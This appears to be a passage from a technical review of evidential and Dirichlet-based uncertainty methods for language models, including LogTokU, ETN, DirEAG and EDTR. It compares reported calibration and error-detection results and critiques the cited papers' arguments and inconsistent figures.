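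| Score | Correctness by BLEURT | Correctness by Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Token entropy | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| LogTokU | 0.73 | 0.61 |

LogTokU did best on average under both definitions, and it needs only one answer per question. But its lead over token entropy fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.8 with the language-model judge, and an AUROC of 0.61 is not much better than chance. The lead also depends on how many tokens are averaged. For LLaMA2-13B, it was 7.3 points with the 25 least reliable tokens but only 0.3 points with all of them.

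A second experiment tested whether epistemic uncertainty can be used to decide when a model should give more than one answer. The models labelled tweets with emotions such as joy or anger, and a tweet could have several correct labels. Each model gave its most likely label and added a second only if its epistemic uncertainty was low. A correct second label added a point to the score, and a wrong one subtracted a point. LLaMA2-13B had a normalized score of 86.2% with this rule, compared with 74.9% when it used entropy instead and 74.2% when it always gave one label. The gain over entropy was smaller for LLaMA3-8B, which scored 97.6% compared with 94.8%. The probability baseline was weak because it added a second label when the top probability was high, which leaves little probability for the second label.

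### An independent test

*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) tested LogTokU on three other models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and Fanar1-9B, which specializes in Arabic. The first number in each cell is LogTokU's AUROC for detecting unreliable answers, and the second is the AUROC of the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
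|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9B | 0.541 / 0.597 | 0.683 / 0.774 | 0.666 / 0.757 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.642 / 0.591 | 0.773 / 0.774 | 0.565 / 0.635 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.489 / 0.545 | 0.611 / 0.806 | 0.791 / 0.683 |

LogTokU was ahead in only two of the nine combinations. Its average score was 0.64, the same as P(True)'s and below the 0.68 for average log-probability. The paper's text reports a strong LogTokU result for Gemma on TruthfulQA, but the table shows that result under mathematics, and the TruthfulQA score was slightly worse than chance.

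Zhou and colleagues did not replicate the method exactly. They averaged over ten tokens, which had worked less well than 25 in the original tests with LLaMA2-13B. They also used the negative product of the two uncertainties instead of its reciprocal, which can change the ranking of answers after averaging. But a method that reads evidence already present in the logits should not lose most of its advantage when the model family and these details change.

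They got better results by training simple classifiers on the model's hidden states, the network's internal activations. A classifier using only the last token's hidden state averaged an AUROC of 0.77, but training it requires labelled answers. *UT-ACA* (2026) also reports better results from trained detectors. Two simple scores, the spread of the top ten logits and the gap between the top two, detected uncertain tokens poorly in Llama-3.1-8B, while an evidential detector trained on labelled tokens reached a mean accuracy of 71%. Neither simple score uses the overall level of the logits, so this result isn't direct evidence about LogTokU.

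Zhou and colleagues also tested the effect of false information in the prompt by having a language model rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to point to wrong answers. They looked at questions that a model usually answered correctly without a passage and usually got wrong with the false one. On these questions, the distribution of epistemic uncertainty became narrower and, for Qwen and Gemma, moved lower, though ideally uncertainty would have risen. The measurement covered only the ten most certain tokens in each answer, so other tokens may have behaved differently.

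The false passage did not change what the model had learned in training. If its logits still rise, they depend not only on how often similar questions appeared in training but also on the prompt, even when the prompt is wrong.

Raw logits may still contain a useful signal. *Semantic Energy* (2025) bases its uncertainty score on logits, without a Dirichlet distribution, and reports an AUROC more than 13% higher than semantic entropy's on questions where semantic entropy is low. Semantic entropy is a weak baseline on such questions, because it can't rank them at all if it is zero for all of them. But the result suggests that logits can help catch errors a model makes consistently.

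### Does training fix the level of the logits?

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities, and the same cross-entropy loss, as logits of 30 and 28. But LogTokU's epistemic uncertainty is 0.050 for the first pair and 0.033 for the second. Ma and colleagues raise this example themselves and argue that training nevertheless constrains the level of the logits.

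Their first argument rewrites the cross-entropy loss as the sum of an evidential loss and some remaining terms, which they interpret as a constraint on the logits. If the first token is correct, the evidential loss is −ln(21/40), or 0.644, for logits of 20 and 18, and 0.660 for logits of 30 and 28. But the total loss is 0.127 in both cases, so the remaining terms must fall by as much as the evidential loss rises. The gradient is also the same in both cases, pushing the first logit up and the second down by an amount proportional to 0.12. Splitting the loss therefore doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits.

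*Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) states the general result that adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the value of the cross-entropy loss nor its slope in the direction of that shift. A developer who watches only this loss therefore can't see the logits' overall level drift.

The second argument is a theorem about a single training step. If training adjusts the logits directly with a step size η, the correct token's logit rises by η(1 − p), where p is its current probability, and every other logit falls by η times its own probability. Over the whole vocabulary, these changes cancel. If the correct token is among the top K, the sum of the top K logits changes by

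η(1 − P)

where P is the total probability of those K tokens. Since P is below 1, the sum rises, and Ma and colleagues conclude that evidence accumulates with training.

However, the increase shrinks as the total probability of the top K tokens, P, approaches 1. Once P reaches 0.999, each further example adds only 0.001η, so seeing a question 3,000 times may add little more evidence than seeing it far less often. The theorem excludes cases where the correct token is outside the top K, in which the sum falls by ηP. It also assumes that each logit can be adjusted separately, but real training changes weights that all questions share, so training on one text can shift the logits for many others.

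However, Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evidential Transformation Network* that minimizing cross-entropy does not determine the total concentration. Suppose a question has four options. In one solution, the correct option has a logit of 0 and the others have −20. In another, every logit is 20 higher, so the correct option has 20 and the others have 0. The loss is practically zero in both. But if we compute evidence with softplus and add 1 for each option, the total concentration is 4.7 in the first and 26.1 in the second. If we replace 20 with larger and larger numbers, the first total stays near 4.7 while the second grows without limit.

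Malinin and Gales had made the same point for parameters computed with the exponential function. The proposition is correct, but it concerns only what the loss determines. The starting weights, the architecture and the training algorithm also influence the logits, so in a particular model their level could still correlate with familiarity. This has to be tested by experiment, and the results may differ between models.

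Training recipes make such differences likely. Many developers add a penalty called z-loss to keep the logits from growing too large. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes an open language model, gives the penalty as 0.0001 · (ln Z)², where Z is the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the vocabulary. If training brought the penalty to its minimum, Z would be 1 and every logit would equal the logarithm of its token's probability. The logits' level would then add no information to the probabilities. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that no logit can be positive at this minimum. LogTokU would then have no valid Dirichlet parameters.

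Another technique, μ-centering, fixes the average logit over the vocabulary at zero, as *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) explains. Without such measures, the overall level of the logits can drift far. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reports logits that became very negative late in training at high learning rates. Z-loss prevented this. In the larger models tested, so did weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The same amount of LogTokU "evidence" may therefore mean different things in models trained differently.

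Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't work for distilled models, which learn to match the output probabilities of a larger model. They say this training loses the strength of the evidence. But ordinary cross-entropy also depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so the same concern applies to models trained that way too. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) nevertheless trains a small model to imitate a commercial one and treats the small model's top logits as evidence.

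### Learning how to rescale the logits

ETN uses labelled data to learn a suitable scale for each question. The language model's weights stay frozen, and the calculation has four steps:

1. The language model computes the logits of the answer options and its last hidden state.
2. Two small networks read the hidden state and predict the two parameters of a gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers.
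3. The software draws 20 multipliers from this distribution and multiplies all the option logits by each one.
4. For each draw, it computes αₖ = softplus(a · zₖ) + b, where a is the multiplier and b is a learned constant shared by all options. It then averages the 20 vectors of mean probabilities.

Like temperature scaling, ETN keeps the options in the same order, so the model's accuracy doesn't change. It adds little computation, because each draw only rescales a few logits. The developer needs access to the logits and the last hidden state, so ETN can't be used with most commercial models.

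For a question labelled A, training moves the output towards Dir(10000, 1, 1, 1). Like Malinin and Gales' original loss, the loss measures the KL divergence from the target to the output. A second penalty keeps the gamma distribution close to a prior, which for language models peaks at 100 with a variance of 5. Chun and colleagues chose a large multiplier because evidential training tends to produce wider gaps between the correct option's logit and the others than cross-entropy does. In their tests, raising the peak improved the ranking of answers, but raising it too far made the ranking worse on one of the two language data sets.

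The developer sets the figure of 10,000 regardless of the training set's size, so the total concentration does not count relevant examples. Chun and colleagues acknowledge the theoretical criticisms of evidential learning and describe ETN's benefits as largely empirical.

ETN also doesn't remove the dependence on the level of the logits, because it multiplies them without first subtracting a constant. With a multiplier of 100 and b = 1, logits of 2 and 0 become Dirichlet parameters of 201 and 1.7, so the first option's confidence is 0.99. Logits of 20 and 18 have the same softmax probabilities but become 2,001 and 1,801, so the confidence is only 0.53. As long as b isn't negative, no positive multiplier can raise the confidence for this second pair above 20/38, or about 0.53. Chun and colleagues don't report the typical level of the option logits, so it is unclear how often this limit matters.

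### Results on familiar questions

Chun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with cross-entropy on the training questions of RACE and OpenBookQA. They then adapted the model with each method on the smaller validation sets and tested it on the test sets. The comparison includes the Dirichlet Meta-Model, an earlier method that predicts Dirichlet parameters from the hidden states of every layer. AUPR and AUROC measure how well the highest option probability ranks right answers above wrong ones.

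| Method | RACE accuracy | AUPR | AUROC | OpenBookQA accuracy | AUPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy fine-tuning | 89.5% | 0.971 | 0.876 | 87.1% | 0.969 | 0.819 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 89.7% | 0.969 | 0.871 | 86.4% | 0.972 | 0.830 |
| Dirichlet Meta-Model | 89.1% | 0.968 | 0.823 | 87.2% | 0.953 | 0.771 |
| Plain EDL | 84.9% | 0.917 | 0.701 | 80.3% | 0.856 | 0.644 |
| IB-EDL | 86.0% | 0.962 | 0.829 | 81.6% | 0.943 | 0.800 |
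| ETN | 89.7% | 0.976 | 0.850 | 88.8% | 0.972 | 0.832 |

ETN has the same accuracy as the model before adaptation. Relative to that model, plain EDL lost 4.8 percentage points on RACE and 8.5 on OpenBookQA, and IB-EDL lost 3.7 and 7.2. Li and colleagues had found no such loss for IB-EDL, but they trained it on full training sets. Chun and colleagues applied both methods to an already fine-tuned model, changing its weights using a small data set, and they attribute the losses to overfitting. Their result is a good reason not to add evidence to a finished model in this way, but a weaker reason to avoid evidential fine-tuning from the start.

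ETN looks better by AUPR than by AUROC. Correct answers are the positive cases here, so a more accurate method has a higher AUPR even if its confidence is uninformative. On OpenBookQA, random confidence scores would give an AUPR of about 0.89 for ETN's answers but only 0.80 for plain EDL's. AUROC doesn't have this bias, and cross-entropy fine-tuning had a higher AUROC than ETN on RACE. With Gemma-2-9B, however, ETN had the best AUROC on RACE, at 0.913, but its 0.827 on OpenBookQA was lower than the 0.880 of an ensemble of three models.

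The Laplace-LoRA baseline probably had a fault. Its AUROC was 0.45 on RACE and 0.41 on OpenBookQA, both worse than chance, although it had performed well in the tests by Li and colleagues.

The total concentration predicted errors less well than the probabilities did. When Chun and colleagues ranked ETN's answers by uncertainty mass instead of by the probabilities, the AUROC fell from 0.850 to 0.777 on RACE and from 0.832 to 0.736 on OpenBookQA. It also fell for the Dirichlet Meta-Model, plain EDL and IB-EDL, and plain EDL's uncertainty mass was slightly worse than chance on OpenBookQA. Combining the concentration with the probabilities might still improve predictions, but the paper doesn't test this.

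None of these figures measures calibration, because AUPR and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores. The main tables report AUPR and the supplement adds AUROC, but neither includes ECE, so ETN's probabilities could be well calibrated, much too high or, because of the limit described above, much too low.

### Comparison with simpler scaling

Chun and colleagues also compared ETN with two simpler ways of rescaling the logits. Static scaling learns one multiplier for all inputs, while adaptive temperature scaling (AdaTS) predicts one for each input. All three methods preserve accuracy. On ImageNet, an image dataset, the simpler methods ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than ETN when the score was the highest probability, but when the score was uncertainty mass, static scaling was about 17% worse than ETN and AdaTS about 10% worse.

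ETN's clearest advantage was in using mutual information to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. With OpenBookQA as the familiar set and exam questions from MMLU as the unfamiliar set, static scaling trailed ETN by about 14%, and AdaTS trailed ETN by about 25%.

Chun and colleagues conclude that the scale must depend on the input. The mutual information figures alone don't support that, because AdaTS adapts to each input and still did worse than static scaling on both OpenBookQA and ImageNet. ETN also differs from the two simpler methods in its prior, which favours large multipliers, and in its loss, which measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction. Either difference could explain part of its advantage.

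Both simpler methods were also trained with an evidential loss, so the comparison doesn't include ordinary temperature scaling, which needs no hidden states. Without that baseline and a measure of calibration, the experiments can't show whether ETN gives better-calibrated confidence than a single well-chosen temperature.

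## Building evidence from repeated predictions

LogTokU and ETN take their evidence from a single set of logits. Other methods run the same question through the model several times, varying the prompt, the weights or the random sampling, and derive the evidence from how well the results agree. Some need only the text of the answers, so they also work with commercial models.

One way to turn agreement into a Dirichlet distribution is to match its spread to the spread of the predictions. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, train many classifiers from different random starting points. For each input, they choose a Dirichlet distribution that matches the means and variances of the classifiers' probabilities. With two options, rearranging the variance formula gives the total concentration:

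α₀ = p̄(1 − p̄) / variance − 1

If two classifiers give answer A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7, the variance is 0.04 and the total concentration is 4.25. If they give it 0.75 and 0.65, the mean is the same but the total concentration is 83. Adding more classifiers does not change the total if the mean and variance stay the same.

The alternative is to count the model's answers as if they were observed labels. Starting from Dir(1, 1), ten samples with seven votes for A give Dir(8, 4), with an uncertainty mass of 0.17. A hundred samples in the same proportion give Dir(71, 31), with an uncertainty mass of 0.02. The model is the same in both cases, so the lower uncertainty mass reflects only a more precise estimate of how often it answers A.

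### Repeated answers are not independent witnesses

With the prompt and weights fixed, one sampled answer doesn't influence the next, so repeated samples are good evidence of how often the model gives each answer. They are much weaker evidence of which answer is true, because every sample depends on the same weights and training text.

Suppose a model gets 80% of two-option questions right, and five of its answers to one question agree. If they came from five separate witnesses, each right 80% of the time and making unrelated mistakes, the probability that the shared answer is right would be

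0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) = 0.999

If the model repeats its first answer every time, the probability is still 0.8. The vote is five to nil in both cases, so any formula that uses only the votes gives them the same probability. Methods that fit the spread have the same weakness, because a shared mistake makes the predictions agree, which raises the total concentration. Calibrating on labelled questions can correct the average confidence for such mistakes but can't identify them.

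### Distilling an ensemble into one model

Evidential distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of a slower system, the teacher. Nemani and colleagues tested two teachers, using Mistral-7B for both the student and the teachers. One teacher, a prompt ensemble called BayesPE, averages the unmodified model's predictions for a text across 10 to 20 prompts with the same meaning, using weights learned from a small labelled set. The other is Laplace-LoRA, from which they drew 10,000 sets of adapter weights, a number they call very conservative.

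For each training text, the teacher supplies several probability vectors pₙ with weights wₙ that sum to one. The student sees the text with a single prompt and outputs Dirichlet parameters. Its loss is the negative log-density of the teacher's predictions:

loss = −Σₙ wₙ ln Dir(pₙ; α)

Substituting the Dirichlet density gives

loss = −ln Γ(α₀) + Σₖ ln Γ(αₖ) − Σₙ wₙ Σₖ (αₖ − 1) ln pₙₖ

The loss is lowest when, for every option k, the average of ln pₖ under the student's distribution equals its weighted average across the teacher's predictions. If two equally weighted prompts give option A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the best fit is about Dir(3.4, 1.4). If they give 0.75 and 0.65, it is about Dir(58, 25). The sum of the best fit's parameters is finite whenever the teacher's predictions differ, whereas training on single labels can increase evidence without limit.

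The researchers also trained an ordinary softmax student on the teacher's average probabilities. This student is a control because it learns from the same teacher but can't represent the spread of the teacher's predictions.

Both students need one pass per text. On the 5,000 Amazon test reviews, the Dirichlet student took 252 seconds and the prompt ensemble took 4,336, so the student was 17 times faster. It was 14 times faster on SST2 (sentences from film reviews), 11 times faster on YouTube comments and 36 times faster on Yahoo questions. These figures exclude training, during which the teacher has to process every training text with every prompt.

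The table gives the ECE on familiar test data, averaged over three runs for the students. Yahoo has ten topic classes, and the other data sets have two classes each.

| Teacher | Data set | Teacher's ECE | Dirichlet student | Softmax student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt ensemble | Amazon | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Prompt ensemble | SST2 | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| Prompt ensemble | YouTube | 0.031 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
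| Prompt ensemble | Yahoo | 0.194 | 0.042 | 0.123 |
| Laplace-LoRA | Amazon | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Laplace-LoRA | SST2 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Laplace-LoRA | YouTube | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Laplace-LoRA | Yahoo | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.009 |

With the prompt ensemble as teacher, the Dirichlet student had a lower ECE than the softmax student on three of the four sets. The largest gap was on Yahoo, but the softmax student's ECE there varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.071). With the better-calibrated Laplace teacher, the softmax student had the lower ECE on three sets. The Dirichlet output is therefore most useful when the teacher is poorly calibrated.

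On YouTube, the Dirichlet student of the prompt ensemble was probably underconfident. Its total concentrations on the test set all lay between 2 and 12. Since each parameter is at least 1, its confidence can't have exceeded 11/12, or 0.917. Its accuracy was 0.900, so its average confidence was at most 0.017 higher than its accuracy. At least 0.04 of its ECE of 0.097 must then come from underconfidence. The ECE also varied with the prompt, from 0.097 with the one the teacher weighted most to 0.079 with the one it weighted least and 0.048 with an average one.

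### How a student can beat its teacher

A perfect copy of the teacher would have the teacher's ECE. On Yahoo, the prompt ensemble had an accuracy of 59.3% but an NLL of 2.17. Giving all ten topics equal probability would give an NLL of 2.30, so the ensemble must have been very confident in many of its wrong answers. The Dirichlet student had an accuracy of 61.0% and an NLL of 1.39.

Nemani and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge transfer alone can't explain this improvement, and they suggest two causes. One is early stopping. The loss doesn't use the true labels, but the researchers used them to choose which training checkpoint to keep. For both Yahoo students, they kept the checkpoint after a single pass through the data, probably before either student had fully copied the teacher's overconfidence. The other cause is the Dirichlet output, which makes extreme confidence harder to reach.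 The softmax student also beat the teacher on Yahoo, which suggests that early stopping is part of the explanation.

Better calibration is therefore not evidence that the student learned the teacher's uncertainty. A stricter test would check whether the student's total concentration is low on the texts where the teacher's predictions disagree. The Dirichlet student also scored higher than the prompt ensemble at detecting unfamiliar text, but it is unclear whether this came from learning the teacher's uncertainty.

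A further experiment suggests that the calibration gain doesn't depend much on evidence that varies between texts. The researchers trained students of the Laplace teacher with different constraints on the total concentration. The table again gives ECE, and K is the number of classes.

| Constraint on the student | Amazon | SST2 | YouTube | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
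| Penalty towards the flat Dirichlet | 0.053 | 0.067 | 0.111 | 0.157 |
| Total fixed at K | 0.077 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.148 |
| Total fixed at 5K | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.031 |
| Total pulled towards a learned average | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.065 | 0.051 |

A student with its total fixed at 5K outputs the same amount of evidence for every text, yet it had better accuracy, ECE, NLL and Brier scores than the unconstrained student on SST2 and YouTube. It did worse on Amazon and Yahoo. Each constrained result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

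Evidential training normally includes a penalty towards the flat distribution, but here the penalty raised ECE on every set. It changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so it probably mainly lowered confidence. The penalty is also less necessary here, because disagreement among the teacher's predictions already limits the evidence.

ECE can miss a more extreme version of this problem. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki trained two evidential classifiers that differed only in whether the weight of this penalty rose gradually enough. Without a gradual enough increase, the classifier gave every class nearly the same probability, and its accuracy fell to chance. Its ECE was still low because its low confidence matched its low accuracy.

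Neither of the teachers that Nemani and colleagues used provides independent evidence. The prompt ensemble's spread shows how sensitive one model is to wording. If Mistral classifies a sarcastic review as positive under every prompt, the student learns a high total concentration for the wrong class. The Laplace teacher varies the adapter around one trained solution, so it may also keep errors from the frozen model. Bootstrap distillation goes further by retraining on different subsets of the data, though its classifiers can still share mistakes.

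### DirEAG: adding up stated confidences

DirEAG needs only a model's text. Xu and colleagues put each mathematics problem to a model with five prompts, which range from asking for caution to encouraging high confidence. Each prompt produces an answer aₗ and a stated confidence qₗ. The prompts come from SteerConf, an earlier method that combines the results by a fixed rule. DirEAG learns the rule from labelled problems:

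1. It corrects each stated confidence with a logistic function, q̃ₗ = σ(bₗ + s · logit(qₗ)). The constant bₗ differs between prompts, and the positive slope s is the same for all.
2. It adds the corrected confidence, multiplied by a weight wₗ for the prompt, to the Dirichlet parameter of the answer.
3. It adds evidence to a "null" option, which means that none of the generated answers is right.
4. It picks the answer with the largest parameter and divides that parameter by the total concentration.
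5. A final logistic function with two adjustable numbers, fitted on labelled problems, turns the result into a probability of being correct.

If the prompts produce m different answers, the parameters are

α(answer) = η / (m + 1) + Σ wₗq̃ₗ

α(null) = η / (m + 1) + β₀ + γ Σ wₗ(1 − q̃ₗ)

The first sum covers the prompts that gave this answer, and the second covers all five prompts. The method also learns η, β₀ and γ, for a total of 14 adjustable parameters before the final step.

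Suppose three prompts produce 42, with corrected confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two produce 36, with corrected confidences of 0.5 and 0.3. With η = 3, β₀ = 0 and every weight and γ equal to 1, the parameters are 3.4 for 42, 1.8 for 36 and 2.8 for the null option. The total is 8, so 42 has a confidence of 0.425 before the final correction.

In this example, the total would be 8 whatever confidences the model stated, because any confidence withheld from an answer goes to the null option. Multiplying η, β₀ and all the weights by ten multiplies every parameter by ten without changing the probabilities. The main training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine the total concentration. DirEAG never uses the total as a measure of uncertainty, so its Dirichlet distribution is in effect a weighted vote with a "none of these" option.

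Xu and colleagues tested DirEAG on GSM8K, SVAMP (simpler arithmetic word problems) and GSM-Hard. The table compares its ECE with that of three baselines and a reduced version of DirEAG. This version counts the answers and ignores their stated confidences, but keeps the learned prompt weights, the null option and the final correction.

| Model and data set | One stated confidence | Agreement of five samples | Mean of five stated confidences | DirEAG | Answer counts, corrected |
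|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.105 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SVAMP | 0.192 | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 0.595 | 0.213 | 0.133 | 0.056 | 0.030 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 0.451 | 0.065 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.041 |
| Mistral-7B, SVAMP | 0.321 | 0.197 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM-Hard | 0.768 | 0.173 | 0.174 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
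| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 0.139 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.050 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SVAMP | 0.178 | 0.095 | 0.109 | 0.042 | 0.031 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM-Hard | 0.501 | 0.282 | 0.285 | 0.043 | 0.044 |

DirEAG had a lower ECE than all six baselines, including SteerConf, in eight of the nine settings. But the comparison favours DirEAG, because it has a final correction fitted on labelled problems and the baselines don't. The reduced version, which has the same correction, had a lower ECE than the full method in four of the nine settings.

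Most of the calibration comes from that last step. For Qwen on GSM8K, ECE was 0.428 before the correction and 0.028 after it. The model got 89.1% of these problems right, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.109 of the 0.428, and the rest must be underconfidence. The Dirichlet mean was far too low to use as a probability of being correct.

Adding the stated confidences still lowered the Brier score in six of the nine settings, usually by a small amount. The clearest gain was for Gemma on GSM-Hard, where the AUROC rose from 0.784 to 0.827 and the Brier score fell from 0.183 to 0.168. DirEAG also had a lower Brier score in every setting than a constant confidence equal to its own accuracy, by 0.021 to 0.086, so it does more than learn the average success rate.

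The prompts affect the answers as well as the confidences. On GSM-Hard, a majority vote over five ordinary samples from Qwen was right 55.9% of the time, compared with 44.6% for DirEAG. For Mistral on GSM8K, DirEAG was right 63.1% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the majority vote. A method with a lower ECE may therefore be the worse choice for someone who mainly needs right answers.

The five prompts use the same model, so they can make the same errors, and the null option only partly accounts for this. The null option's average probability was higher on problems where every generated answer was wrong than on problems the method got right. But if all five prompts produce the same answer with a corrected confidence of 0.9, the settings in the example give that answer a probability of 0.75 whether it is right or wrong. The final correction then moves this probability towards the share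 of such answers that were right in the labelled problems.

### Evidential Semantic Entropy

Semantic entropy measures disagreement among a model's sampled answers. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor et al., 2026) extends it to two kinds of ignorance that it leaves out. "Evidential" here refers to evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, so the method assigns belief masses to sets of answers instead of using Dirichlet counts.

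Total ignorance comes from answers the model could have given but that didn't appear in the sample. Suppose someone asks where a painter was born and the sample contains "Paris", with a probability of 0.5, and "France", with 0.2. The remaining 0.3 belongs to answers that weren't sampled. Ordinary semantic entropy uses only the sampled answers, while evidence theory can assign the 0.3 to the set of all possible answers.

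Partial ignorance comes from how observed answers relate in meaning. "France" doesn't contradict "Paris", but it doesn't imply it either, so semantic entropy puts the two in separate groups and treats them as competing answers. Evidence theory can assign the 0.2 to a set of French places that includes Paris, which the usual evidential classifier can't do. The belief in Paris is then 0.5, the mass committed to Paris alone, and its plausibility is 1, the total mass that doesn't rule Paris out.

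The idea developed from *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (2025), which tested the probability of unobserved answers alone as an uncertainty score. The results were encouraging, but the score did not reflect how probability was divided among the answers that did appear. If a model gives Paris and Lyon a probability of 0.49 each, the score is only 0.02, even though the two answers are equally likely. The researchers proposed using evidence theory to combine the two sources of uncertainty, and also wanted to model relations such as that between a city and its country more directly.

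Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues report that the new method significantly improves uncertainty estimates. This claim concerns the method's usefulness as a score and doesn't establish that the belief masses are calibrated probabilities.

The unobserved mass shrinks as more answers are sampled, even though the model has not changed. With long answers, it may be large only because a sentence can be worded in many ways. It also measures how likely the model is to give a different answer, which can be small even when the observed answer is wrong. If a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.98 as the capital of Australia, one sample naming Sydney leaves only 0.02 unobserved. Each further sample is likely to repeat the mistake, and the belief masses would not reveal it.

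### EDTR: the shape of several reasoning chains

DirEAG and Evidential Semantic Entropy compare a model's final answers. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Confidence via Topological and Dirichlet Risk Analysis* (2025) introduces EDTR ("Enhanced Dirichlet and Topology Risk"), which instead compares the reasoning that leads to those answers. The model writes five step-by-step solutions, and EDTR scores them in two ways.

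For the geometric score, a small sentence encoder turns each solution into a vector of 384 numbers. Eight measures describe how tightly the five vectors cluster. They include the variation in the vectors' distances, their average similarity in direction and the share of outliers. A weighted sum combines the eight measures into one risk score. The researchers call this score topological and also describe computing connected components and loops in the set of vectors, but the eight measures use only distances, angles and clusters.

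For the Dirichlet score, the software calculates the variance and entropy of the token probabilities in each solution, which gives ten numbers. A small neural network converts these into Dirichlet parameters, using softplus and adding 1. A logistic function then combines the geometry score and the Dirichlet score, weighted 60% and 40%. The ten numbers measure how sure the model was of its tokens, but not which answers it reached or whether they agreed. The paper doesn't define the options of the Dirichlet distribution for mathematics problems, where any number could be the answer.

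The published formulas can't be quite what the researchers intended. One third of the Dirichlet score is supposed to measure how sharp the distribution is:

1 / (1 + Σₖ [ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀)])

The sum is below −1 for every Dirichlet distribution with two or more options, so this "confidence" is always negative (−0.13 for Dir(7, 1, 1, 1), for example). In the final formula, a positive weight on the risk score would also make confidence rise as the solutions move apart. The code may use different signs.

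The researchers tested EDTR on competition mathematics (AIME), GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and stock price prediction. The table gives averages over the four tasks. GrACE trains a model to produce special confidence tokens, Credence prompts a model to reassess its confidence after feedback, and RENT uses reinforcement learning to make a model's outputs more certain.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
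|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GrACE | 17.5% | 0.524 | 0.301 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Credence | 30.0% | 0.495 | 0.193 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RENT | 50.0% | 0.446 | 0.846 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | EDTR | 55.0% | 0.306 | 0.221 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GrACE | 30.0% | 0.288 | 0.220 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Credence | 28.8% | 0.488 | 0.052 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | RENT | 47.5% | 0.549 | 0.856 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | EDTR | 45.0% | 0.197 | 0.333 |

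EDTR had the lowest ECE on both models and on a third, GPT-OSS-20B, but Credence had a lower Brier score than EDTR on all three. EDTR's Brier score on Qwen was 0.333, which is worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would give.

Some of these numbers are inconsistent. Under the usual definitions, the Brier score can't be smaller than the square of the ECE, and averaging over tasks doesn't change that. The table lists an ECE of 0.488 and a Brier score of 0.052 for Credence on Qwen, but that ECE requires a Brier score of at least 0.238. The abstract gives EDTR's average ECE as 0.287, but the results for the three models average 0.259. The claimed 41% improvement is also slightly off, since 0.259 is about 38% below the best baseline's 0.420.

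The test was probably also small. The paper doesn't state the number of questions, but every accuracy in its results table matches a multiple of 1/80 after rounding, as it would with 20 questions per task. With so few questions, chance alone could produce sizeable differences in ECE.

On AIME, the researchers report an accuracy of 100% and an ECE of 0.432. If every answer was right, the average confidence was about 0.57, so the method was badly underconfident on the task where it was most accurate. The researchers also don't test the geometric and Dirichlet scores separately, so the experiment can't show whether the Dirichlet part helps.

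Similar solutions are weak evidence of a right answer. Two solutions that follow the same steps but calculate 17 × 24 as 408 and 398 may have nearly identical vectors, although only 408 is correct. If a model misunderstands a problem in the same way five times, the vectors cluster tightly even though all five solutions are wrong. The researchers call it a fundamental limitation that consistent reasoning can't guarantee correctness. The method also needs labelled examples to set the final weights, and the researchers warn that those weights may not carry over to other subjects.

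## Reliability on unfamiliar inputs

Most of the results so far come from questions like those used to train or adjust the method. An uncertainty method can help with unfamiliar inputs by detecting them, which means giving them higher uncertainty than familiar inputs, or by staying calibrated on them. Researchers measure detection with AUROC or AUPR, treating familiar and unfamiliar inputs as the two classes. They measure calibration with ECE or NLL on the unfamiliar inputs alone.

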